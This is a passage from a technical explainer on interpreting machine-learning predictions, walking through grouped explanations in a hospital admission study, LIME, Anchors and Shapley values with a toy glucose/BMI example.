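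Krause and colleagues made the algorithm pick a feature at random to remove and then continue. If it removes "high glucose" first, removing "high BMI" then flips the prediction. A final step puts back any feature that turned out not to matter, since the algorithm may have removed several irrelevant ones. For A, both features have to stay out, so the explanation is "high glucose and high BMI". Prospector's automatic scan can't find this explanation. The algorithm can take hours even on a small dataset, so the explanations must be computed before the analyst starts work.

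### The more accurate model was less useful

The hospital project lasted a year and involved a doctor and a machine-learning expert from NYU Langone Medical Center, who both co-wrote the paper. They wanted to predict whether an emergency patient would be admitted. Preparing a hospital bed takes about two hours, and the patient occupies an emergency bed in the meantime, so an early prediction would free up space. The earliest useful information was the list of drugs the emergency doctor had ordered.

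The first dataset had 5,980 patients and 398 drugs. The team trained four kinds of model and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Three scored 0.79 or 0.80 on patients excluded from training. The team chose one of these, a neural network, and grouped its predictions by explanation.

The explanations for some groups made medical sense. Ibuprofen pointed towards discharge, while the antibiotic vancomycin and the heart-failure drug furosemide pointed towards admission. The explanation for the largest group was sodium chloride, the salt solution in an intravenous drip, and many of that group's predictions were wrong. The team looked at individual records and found that the model predicted discharge for patients who had received only the drip and admission for those who had received other drugs too. A drip alone mostly just hydrates a patient, so it is a poor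 clue to how ill the patient is.

Another weak group had received diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast agent for scans. The order shows that a doctor wanted a scan, but the decision to admit depends on the scan's result, which retraining on drug orders could not supply. The records of patients who had received only two drugs for lung disease contained nothing else that might distinguish those who were admitted from those who weren't.

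The team therefore collected new data, including diagnoses, on 154,580 patients. When they trained models on the drugs alone, for comparison with the first dataset, the best AUC fell to 0.68. The grouped explanations suggested that this was because 62,776 patients in the test data, about half, had no drugs on record. The model predicted that these patients would go home, but 11,394 of them were admitted.

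That is 18%, close to the 20% admission rate for all patients. If these patients had really needed no medication, far fewer should have been admitted, so Krause and colleagues suspected a recording error. Excluding these patients brought the AUC back to 0.80. As with the glucose valley, the model had treated a gap in the records as a fact about the patient.

Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88, but almost every explanation now consisted of diagnoses, and doctors record the final diagnosis at about the time they decide whether to admit the patient. The predictions were largely based on how often each diagnosis led to admission, and they came too late to save any time. One of the largest groups had the diagnosis "Unspecified", and about 80% of its 2,619 patients were admitted. An old hospital policy had let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so even a missing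 diagnosis predicted admission.

The team concluded that the model that used only drug data was the more useful of the two, despite its lower AUC. Its users would know which drugs gave a reliable signal and could wait for the doctor's decision in the other cases.

This is better evidence than the glucose example, because the explanations changed what the team did. They also led the doctor and the machine-learning expert to notice possible problems in the hospital itself, such as patients sent home with drugs that usually indicate a serious condition. But the experts had helped to design the tool they were testing, and nobody tried to reach the same conclusions without it. Counting the patients with no drugs would have revealed the 62,776, and an experienced modeller might spot the timing problem from the column names. The workflow handles only yes/no features that a person can understand,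 and examines one model at a time.

### One hundred people and two housing models

*A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2018) reported a controlled comparison in which 100 participants examined two models that sorted houses into high and low prices. One model was 82% accurate. The other was 88% accurate but was trained on biased data in which larger houses tended to be cheaper, so the better answer was to trust the less accurate model.

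The participants were in four groups of 25. Two groups saw a table of individual houses, and two saw histograms that summarized many houses at once. In each pair, only one group also received explanations of the predictions. This design separates the effect of explaining predictions from the effect of grouping them, which the hospital study could not do.

Grouped explanations helped people detect the bias significantly more than individual explanations. Krause and colleagues concluded that individual explanations may even make people worse at the task, possibly because the bias is a pattern across houses. An explanation of one house gives the reader more to look at without making the pattern easier to see, whereas a histogram of living area shows it directly.

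A quarter of the participants who noticed the bias still preferred the biased model. One wrote, "If the data says it's true, then it's true I suppose." The hospital team had turned down the more accurate model in a similar situation, but they knew how the data had been produced and what the predictions were for. The participants in the housing study had only common sense to weigh against a higher score.

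The results are statistically fragile. Krause and colleagues reported four p-values, 0.036 and 0.031 for detecting the bias and 0.048 and 0.098 for trusting the right model, and compared each with the usual threshold of 0.05. With four tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is higher than 5%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125, which none of the results would meet. With 25 people per group, a few different answers could also have changed the outcome. Krause and colleagues described the paper as work in progress and left open whether experts would respond differently. The study gives good reason to doubt that showing people an explanation always helps, but it does not firmly establish how much grouping helps.

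### Searching for the change instead of guessing it

Like Prospector, other tools let the user change a value and watch the prediction, but they were also meant to help the user decide what to change. Patient A is a useful test for them because lowering A's predicted risk requires changing both glucose and BMI.

Google's What-If Tool, which Wexler and colleagues described in 2019, lets a user edit a record and run the model again, much as Prospector does. It can also find the most similar record in the dataset that gets a different prediction. For patient A, this is patient C, the only one of the four with a low risk. The two records differ in both glucose and BMI, which is the clue missing from Prospector's list. Since C is a real patient, C's combination of values must be possible.

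The comparison can also include irrelevant differences. B's nearest low-risk neighbour is also C, and their glucose differs by 25 mg/dL even though only BMI matters for B. The user has to change the values one by one to find out which differences affect the prediction.

ViCE, by Gomez and colleagues (2020), looks for the smallest set of changes that flips the model's prediction. An ideal search would return BMI alone for B and both features for A. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated ViCE on applications for home-equity credit, where a rejected applicant wants to know what would have to change for approval. This result is more direct than a set of curves but contains less information. For B, it would give the need to get below a BMI of 30 without showing that every value above 30 has the same risk.

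Gamut, which Hohman and colleagues published in 2019, avoids the problem of combinations by working only with models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, so one curve per feature describes the model completely. The toy model is not of this type. If high glucose and high BMI each added 0.8 to the risk, A's risk would be 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.7, which is impossible for a probability. Gamut's curves therefore hide no interactions, but it can't explain other types of model.

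Hohman and colleagues watched 12 professional data scientists use Gamut to learn how they interpret models, not to show that Gamut was better than another tool. The participants wanted explanations for different reasons and adapted them to their audience, giving up some completeness for simplicity. It is therefore hard to name one best display, since a person debugging a model may want every curve while a manager may want a single sentence.

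### Many curves and many features

Two tools from 2025 again focus on response curves. PDPilot, by Kerrigan and colleagues, ranks and filters partial dependence plots, so an analyst with hundreds of features can start with the most interesting plots. It also clusters individual patients' curves by shape. In the running example, the glucose curves for A and B are flat and would form one cluster, while those for C and D jump at 126 and would form another. An analyst who sees the two clusters can then look for what the members of each have in common, which here is BMI.

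PDPilot groups curves, and the hospital workflow groups explanations, because there are too many to read one by one. The workflow groups patients if the same features decide their predictions, while PDPilot groups them if their predictions respond to one feature in the same way.

FINCH instead starts from the patient and narrows the average curve to people who resemble that patient in one feature after another. The group can shrink quickly. If one patient in ten counts as similar on each added feature, and the features are unrelated, 4,000 patients become 400, then 40, then 4. With only 4 people left, a step in the curve may reflect one person's record. Requiring a looser resemblance keeps more people in the group, but they are less like the patient.

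## How LIME fits a simple model to perturbed copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes several features at once, so it can detect what Prospector's scan misses in patient A. It fits a simple formula, called a *surrogate model*, to altered copies of an instance. The surrogate imitates the original model only near that instance, and its coefficients are the explanation. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the method by January 2025.

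### From one instance to a weighted fit

LIME first describes the instance as a list of components that can each be on or off. Each perturbed copy keeps the components that are on and replaces the ones that are off. Patient A has two components, glucose and BMI. In the example, a component that is off takes C's value, which is 100 for glucose and 24 for BMI.

LIME then makes the copies by switching components off at random, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which components are on, giving more weight to copies closer to the original instance. Each component's coefficient is its attribution.

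Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an instance $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate, and $G$ is the set of surrogates allowed, such as all linear formulas. For each copy, $g$ takes the list of zeros and ones, $z'$, while $f$ takes the same copy as an ordinary input, $z$. Each copy is weighted by $\pi_x(z)$, so $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. For linear formulas it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ components and infinite otherwise, so $K$ is the maximum length of the explanation.

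The weight depends on the distance $D$ between the copy and the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the software's version as

$$\pi_x(z) = e^{-D^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*. A small width ignores all but the closest copies, and a very large one treats all copies alike. (The LIME paper prints the formula without the 2, so the same width means something different there.)

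Finding the best $K$ components exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the lasso, a type of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the formula again with only those components. The current software uses other shortcuts to choose them and fits the formula by ridge regression, which slightly penalizes large coefficients. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 copies took less than 3 seconds on a laptop. For a large image network it took about 10 minutes.

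### Tables, text and images

The documentation for the LIME software gives different defaults for each type of data:

| Data | Component | Meaning of "off" | Copies | Kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | A column's value staying in the same quarter of the data | A value from another quarter | 5,000 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Text | A distinct word | Every occurrence deleted | 5,000 | 25 |
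| Images | A patch of similar neighbouring pixels | The patch's average colour | 1,000 | 0.25 |

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out that the widths for text and images are effectively the same, because the software multiplies distances between texts by 100.

Tables need the most preparation. LIME splits each numerical column into quarters with equal numbers of training rows, so an explanation can refer to a range, such as "glucose between 118 and 131", instead of just a column. To make a copy, LIME picks a quarter at random for each numerical column and draws a value from it. The column is on if this is the quarter that contains the original value, so it is on in only about a quarter of the copies. "Off" is vaguer than in the example, since a copy of A with glucose off could have a reading of 90 or 180. A column of categories, such as blood type, is on if the category stays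 the same.

The copies depend only on which quarters the patient's values fall in. If A's glucose of 127 and B's of 125 are in the same quarter, both patients get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, even though the model's prediction depends on BMI only for B.

Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for simple models, LIME attributes nothing to features the model doesn't use, and that for a linear model each feature's attribution is proportional to its coefficient. But the constant of proportionality depends on the binning and can be zero. In one test they explained a linear model with ten features, whose values were spread evenly between −10 and 10. The attributions were clearly nonzero with four bins per feature, but all fell to nearly zero with five, because the instance was then in the middle bin of each feature, where moves to other bins raise the prediction about as much as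 they lower it.

For text and images, the weight of a copy depends only on the share of its components that are switched off. At the default width, the weight is 0.98 with a tenth of them off, 0.50 with half off, and 0.0003 with all of them off. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, explain that the image version switches each patch off with a probability of one half and usually highlights the five patches with the largest positive coefficients. They warn that a patch the model relies on can get a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks much like the original. For example, filling a clear blue sky with its average colour hardly changes the picture.

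Some of a model's behaviour can't be explained by patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour is spread over the whole picture, so no list of patches explains the label.

### Patients A and B

Two components allow only four kinds of copy. If all four count equally, the best linear fit for patient A is

$$g = 0.3 + 0.4\,z'_{\text{glucose}} + 0.4\,z'_{\text{BMI}}$$

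| Glucose | BMI | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Off | On | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| On | Off | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Off | Off | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

LIME gives glucose and BMI 0.4 each, whereas removing one feature at a time gave both zero. LIME's result explains A's high risk much better. But the surrogate is off by 0.2 at every point, and for A it predicts a risk of 1.1, which is impossible. A linear formula can't represent "either is enough", because each switch has to add the same amount whether the other is on or off.

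For patient B, however, the model outputs 0.9 whenever BMI is on and 0.1 whenever it is off, so $0.1 + 0.8\,z'_{\text{BMI}}$ matches all four copies. Glucose gets a coefficient of 0 and BMI gets 0.8. Because the fit is exact, changing the weights of the copies doesn't change these coefficients.

A's two attributions add up to 0.8, the full difference between A and C, but LIME doesn't guarantee this. If a patient had three risk factors that were each sufficient, the same calculation would give each of them 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Attributions also shrink when the prediction depends on every component being present. Garreau and Mardaoui tested a detector that fires only if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright. Each additional patch the shape spanned halved the coefficients, so with four patches each gets about 1/8, even though darkening any one of them would turn the detector off.

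### How local is local?

The equal weights above correspond to an extremely large kernel width. With a smaller width, the copy with both features off gets less weight than the others. It is the only copy of A with a low predicted risk, so if its weight falls to zero, the three remaining copies all have a predicted risk of 0.9. A flat surface then fits them perfectly, and both attributions are zero.

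Let $a = e^{-1/2\sigma^2}$ be the weight of a copy with one feature off. The copy with both off then has the weight $a^2$, and working out the best fit gives each of A's features

$$0.8 \times \frac{a}{1 + a}$$

| Kernel width | Weight, one off | Weight, both off | Attribution of each feature | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 1.06 (default for two columns) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
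| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The last two columns both measure fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the model, but one improves and the other worsens as the width narrows. The typical error (the weighted root mean square error) shrinks because the model's output varies less among the copies that still count. R², the share of that variation which the surrogate reproduces, falls towards zero. At a width of 0.3, the surrogate has almost no typical error but reproduces very little of the variation, and its attributions have practically vanished.

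LIME's software returns R² with each explanation, so users can check for a poor fit. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, averages R² over all its test cases. It reports that LIME did badly on a neural network that predicted energy use, because the effect of building type was very non-linear.

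Researchers disagree about which widths are sensible. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, write that the default for tables "cannot be regarded as truly local". The weights support this, since even a copy with every column changed has a weight of 0.41. The number of columns doesn't affect this weight, because the squared distance and the squared width both grow in proportion to that number. On a neural network trained on diabetes data, the researchers measured a typical error of 0.018 for LIME at a width of 0.1 and 0.242 at the default. Some of the improvement at the narrower width may not mean a better explanation, as with patient A, because even a constant can match a model that barely changes nearby.

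Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths instead. In their tests on a model trained on wine data, the coefficients settled down at large widths and were zero at a width of zero. In between, one of them changed sign, so the same feature could appear to raise or lower the prediction depending on the setting. (At tiny widths the software would shrink even B's attribution, because the ridge penalty starts to matter when the copies carry almost no weight.)

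A large width makes the explanation hardly local. A feature's coefficient becomes proportional to the difference between the average prediction over copies where the feature stays in its quarter and the average over all copies. The coefficient is stable, but it describes the model's behaviour over the whole range of the data.

Experiments can't identify a correct width, because outside toy examples nobody knows the true local importance of a feature. *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes this point after finding that slightly different widths could produce very different coefficients on records of 1,000 German credit applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats locality as an assumption about which changes should count as nearby. For patient A, that means deciding whether a person with both C's glucose and C's BMI is close enough to matter.

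Published uses of LIME make this decision differently. The default width in the R version is a third larger than the one above, according to SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood*. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and only 200 copies, made by adding random noise to the instance. A paper that reports LIME results without the settings therefore leaves out much of the method.

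Another response to a poor fit is a more flexible surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the straight lines with lines that can bend, and drew the copies from close to the instance instead of reweighting distant ones. These changes reduced the error on the diabetes network from 0.242 to 0.139 at the default width. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) allows a small decision tree, which could represent A's "either is enough" exactly. However, a tree or a bent line is harder to read than one number per feature.

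### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and limited each model to ten words per review so that they knew which words it used. LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words on average. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, for the same reason that single-feature removal fails for patient A.

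They then tested whether explanations help people choose between models. They compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with one trained on a cleaned version of the same messages. The first was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites about Christianity and atheism (57.3% versus 69.0%). Workers recruited online, 100 for each condition, saw explanations of a few predictions from both classifiers, and most chose the one that was more accurate on the websites.

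The workers also did better when a program selected predictions whose explanations together covered many important words without repeating each other than when it selected them at random. LIME beat one-at-a-time removal, although most people still chose correctly with that method's explanations.

In a third test, other online workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people did the first round, and after three rounds there were 250 retrained classifiers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the websites rose even though the workers knew nothing about machine learning and had never seen the websites.

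The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. It learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

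| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, which helps explain why the example became famous. But the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also ideal for LIME, since snow fills whole patches of a picture and anybody can recognize it. The experiment is good evidence that patches can expose this kind of fault, but it provides little evidence about subtler ones.

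### Rules that state where they apply

A LIME explanation doesn't specify which other instances it applies to. A reader who learns that BMI contributed 0.8 to B's risk might assume it contributed the same amount to A's. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates the problem with a sentence from a film review. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive verdict, and a reader might wrongly expect it to do the same in "not good".

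Their alternative is an *anchor*, a rule that is enough to fix the prediction almost regardless of the other features. An anchor for the film review is "if the text contains *not* and *bad*, predict positive". The search for anchors also relies on perturbation, since it holds the features in the rule fixed, changes the rest and checks whether the model gives the same answer. For a rule $R$ and an instance $x$,

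$$\text{precision}(R) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid R \text{ holds for } z\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(R) = P\bigl(R \text{ holds for } z\bigr)$$

where $z$ is a randomly perturbed instance and $f$ gives the predicted class. Precision is how often the rule is right where it applies, and coverage is how often it applies. An anchor must have a precision of at least 95% by default, and among the rules that qualify, the one with the highest coverage is best.

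If the four example patients supply the perturbed values, and a risk of 0.9 counts as "high", some candidate rules score as follows:

| Patient | Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (high) | No conditions | 75% | 100% |
| A (high) | Glucose ≥ 126 | 100% | 50% |
| A (high) | BMI ≥ 30 | 100% | 50% |
| B (high) | Glucose < 126 | 50% | 50% |
| B (high) | BMI ≥ 30 | 100% | 50% |
| C (low) | Glucose < 126 | 50% | 50% |
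| C (low) | Glucose < 126 and BMI < 30 | 100% | 25% |

Anchors can express the "or" that LIME's linear formula could not. Each of A's two rules holds exactly for the model, without the 0.2 error. But the search returns only one of them, and a doctor who reads "glucose ≥ 126, therefore high risk" may not realize that A's BMI alone would have been enough. An anchor gives a sufficient reason, not a list of everything that contributed. Treating it as advice would also be a mistake, because if A's glucose fell below 126, the rule would no longer apply but the predicted risk would not fall.

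The search begins with no conditions and adds one at a time, keeping the ten most promising rules at each step. The program has to estimate each rule's precision by running the model on perturbed copies, so it spends most of its runs on rules that are hard to tell apart. It accepts a rule once it is confident enough that the precision is above the threshold. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that, for text, the standard software looks for the shortest acceptable rule, since short rules tend to apply more often.

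Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by asking 26 students to predict what a model would do on new instances. The students could answer "I don't know". One of the models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

| Income model | Correct, when they answered | Share they answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
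| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |

Students with an anchor were faster and made no mistakes, but they answered fewer than half the questions. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that students with LIME answered more of all the questions correctly, about 61% against 43%, but also got about 28% wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In medicine, knowing when an explanation doesn't apply seems very useful.

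Anchor users weren't always more accurate. After a second explanation of the income model, LIME users scored 89.9% and anchor users 87.4%, though differences of a few points mean little with so few students. On a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the two groups were level after one explanation, but after a second, LIME users' accuracy fell to 72.9% while anchor users' stayed at 95.8%. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and many found applying them easier than adding up LIME's weights.

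Anchors require numerical features to be split into ranges first, which the Alan Turing Institute lists as a limitation because the cut-offs can be arbitrary. If the nearest cut-off for glucose were 120 instead of 126, the rule "glucose ≥ 120" would include people whom the toy model classifies as low-risk. Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same new instance.

Anchors work worst near a decision boundary, where almost any change flips the prediction. For one man whose estimated probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation, race and marital status. Few other people would meet all nine, and the rule shows little except that the prediction was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, because its weights at least show which features push the prediction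 each way.

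## How Shapley values share a prediction among features

*Occlusion* is the image equivalent of the single-feature removal that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used in their 2008 method. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct label at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, text on the car produced the strongest signal in one of the network's inner layers, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel.

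Occlusion has the same weakness as other methods that remove one feature at a time. If a photograph showed two Pomeranians, covering only one would leave the predicted probability of "Pomeranian" high. A square large enough to cover both would show their effect, but someone would have to think of trying it.

### Adding features in every order

In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009) measured the effect of removing subsets of features instead of only single features. They retrained the model without each subset to see how its prediction changed. This requires one training run per subset and access to the training data and the learning algorithm, so the method wasn't model-agnostic. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the original model and averaged its predictions over replacement values.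 They also proved that their attributions match a formula Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players.

Here the players are the features. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the features in the set $S$ keep the patient's values and all others take reference values. The *Shapley value* of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

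where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes when the features join one at a time in random order.

Two features have only two orderings. With C's values as the reference, patients A and B work out as follows:

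| Patient | Order of joining | Glucose adds | BMI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Glucose, then BMI | 0.8 | 0 |
| A | BMI, then glucose | 0 | 0.8 |
| A | **Average** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
| B | Glucose, then BMI | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | BMI, then glucose | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | **Average** | **0** | **0.8** |

Adding A's attributions to C's risk of 0.1 gives 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9, and adding B's gives 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.9. Single-feature removal fails for A because it measures only what a feature adds when it joins *last*, which the table shows is zero for both of A's features.

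If any one of a patient's three risk factors were enough to raise the prediction by the full 0.8, whichever was added first would contribute all of it, and averaging over all orders would give each a Shapley value of about 0.27. LIME's equally weighted fit gave each factor 0.2, which left 0.2 of the 0.8 unassigned.

### The properties that single out the formula

Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of these properties:

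| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the base, $v(\varnothing)$ |
| Symmetry | Two features that always make the same change get the same value |
| Dummy | A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero |
| Additivity | If two models' outputs are added together, so are each feature's values |

Additivity is useful for a hospital that averages the risk scores of several models, because it can average the attributions too.

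Lundberg and Lee used a different list of properties for SHAP. *Local accuracy* is another name for efficiency. *Missingness* gives zero attribution to any feature absent from the instance. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution must not fall. They claimed that only Shapley values satisfy all three properties, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) showed that this claim is false as stated, though it can be corrected.

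Suppose a rule always adds glucose before BMI. For patient A, glucose then gets 0.8 and BMI gets 0. These attributions sum to the right total, and neither value is missing from A's record. The rule is also consistent, because each attribution is what the feature adds at one fixed step, and that amount can't fall if the feature adds at least as much in every combination. Requiring symmetry as well rules out this division, so A's equal split depends on a decision to treat the features alike.

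### Avoiding the full calculation

An exact calculation needs a prediction for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features, or about $10^{30}$ predictions for 100 features. Averaging over 100 background rows multiplies that number by 100. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model.

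Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by sampling orderings. To estimate one feature's value, their program draws a random ordering of the features and a random replacement row. It then makes two copies of the patient's row, both of which keep the patient's values for features earlier in the ordering and take replacement values for later ones. One copy also keeps the patient's value for the feature being estimated, while the other takes the replacement value. The difference between the two predictions is one sample, and the estimate is the average of many samples. For A's glucose, with C as the only replacement row, each sample is either 0.8 or 0, and the average approaches 0.4.

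The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is

$$m = \frac{z^2 \sigma^2}{e^2}$$

where $e$ is the largest acceptable error, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the samples, and $z$ is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. In the worst case, with a variance of 1, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that an error below 0.01 takes about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are. A's glucose has a variance of 0.16, so a little over 10,000 would do. Accepting an error of 0.1 instead of 0.01 makes the work a hundred times smaller.

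Each sample takes two predictions. In the worst case, 20 features would need 2.6 million predictions, more than the exact calculation, which needs about a million with a single reference. Sampling saves predictions when there are more features, since 100 features would need 13 million instead of $10^{30}$. On a laptop of the time, most explanations took less than a minute. A dataset on irregular heartbeats with 279 features was too large, and one model needed more than an hour for a single explanation.

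Lundberg and Lee found another shortcut, which they called *Kernel SHAP*. LIME's regression on perturbed copies also produces Shapley values if it has the right weights and no penalty for complexity. A copy that keeps $k$ of the patient's $n$ values needs the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features out of $n$. The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $n$. In practice this means that the fitted formula must match the model exactly at the reference and at the patient. With four features, the weights compare with LIME's default for tables like this:

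| Values kept | Number of such copies | Kernel SHAP weight | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | 0.41 |

LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the patient's values are replaced in a copy. Kernel SHAP gives a copy with three values replaced the same weight as a copy with one replaced, so its fit isn't local in LIME's sense.

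For patient A, Kernel SHAP's formula is $0.1 + 0.4\,z'_{\text{glucose}} + 0.4\,z'_{\text{BMI}}$, where each $z'$ is 1 if the copy keeps A's value and 0 otherwise. LIME's equally weighted fit had the same two coefficients but an intercept of 0.3, and it was off by 0.2 for all four copies. Kernel SHAP's formula matches the model exactly for A and C but gives 0.5 for the two mixed copies, where the model gives 0.9. Attributions can therefore add up to the prediction even when the formula they come from is inaccurate for copies that keep only some of the patient's values.

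With many features, Kernel SHAP also has to sample subsets, so its results are estimates too. Lundberg and Lee tested it on a decision tree that used 10 features and another that used only 3 of 100, repeating each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy to sampling orderings with fewer runs of the model.

### Compared with whom?

All the attributions so far explain why a patient's risk differs from C's. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed that when a method draws replacement rows from background data, without regard to the values it leaves in place, the result is an average of such one-to-one comparisons. Changing the background data therefore changes the question. The table gives the attributions for A and B against C, against D (glucose 140, BMI 26), and against all four patients together:

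| Compared with | A: glucose | A: BMI | B: glucose | B: BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| All four patients | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

B and D have the same risk for different reasons. Giving D's record B's lower glucose would remove the risk, and then giving it B's higher BMI would restore it, so the two attributions cancel out. When B is compared with all four patients, the base is their average risk of 0.7, which leaves only 0.2 to explain. B's glucose now has a negative attribution, even though it has no effect on B's prediction while BMI stays at 31.

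A doctor who wants to know why B is at higher risk than a healthy person should use healthy people as the background, while a hospital manager who wants to know what distinguishes B from the other patients should use those patients. Both should check which background their software uses by default, because it may not fit their question.

Merrick and Taly demonstrated how much the choice matters with a model that recommends applicants to a moving company. In their data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One version of the model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who lift well. For a man who lifts well, the exact attributions are:

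| Source of replacement values | Any man: sex | Any man: lifting | Strong men only: sex | Strong men only: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who share the values left in place (SHAP's original definition) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| All applicants (Kernel SHAP) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Every possible value equally often (Štrumbelj and Kononenko) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model that recommends any man does not use lifting, yet lifting gets half the credit in the top row. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict the recommendation. An auditor who saw only those two numbers would underestimate how much the model discriminates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) confirms that an unused feature is certain to get zero credit only if the replacement values do not depend on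 the features left in place.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that credit for an unused feature can also be helpful, because it may reveal that the model relies on a proxy for something sensitive. But such credit depends on which columns the analyst includes. If the records listed BMI twice, either copy would reveal the other, so A's glucose would get a third of the total instead of half, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Replacing values without regard to the features left in place avoids this problem but can create combinations that no real person has.

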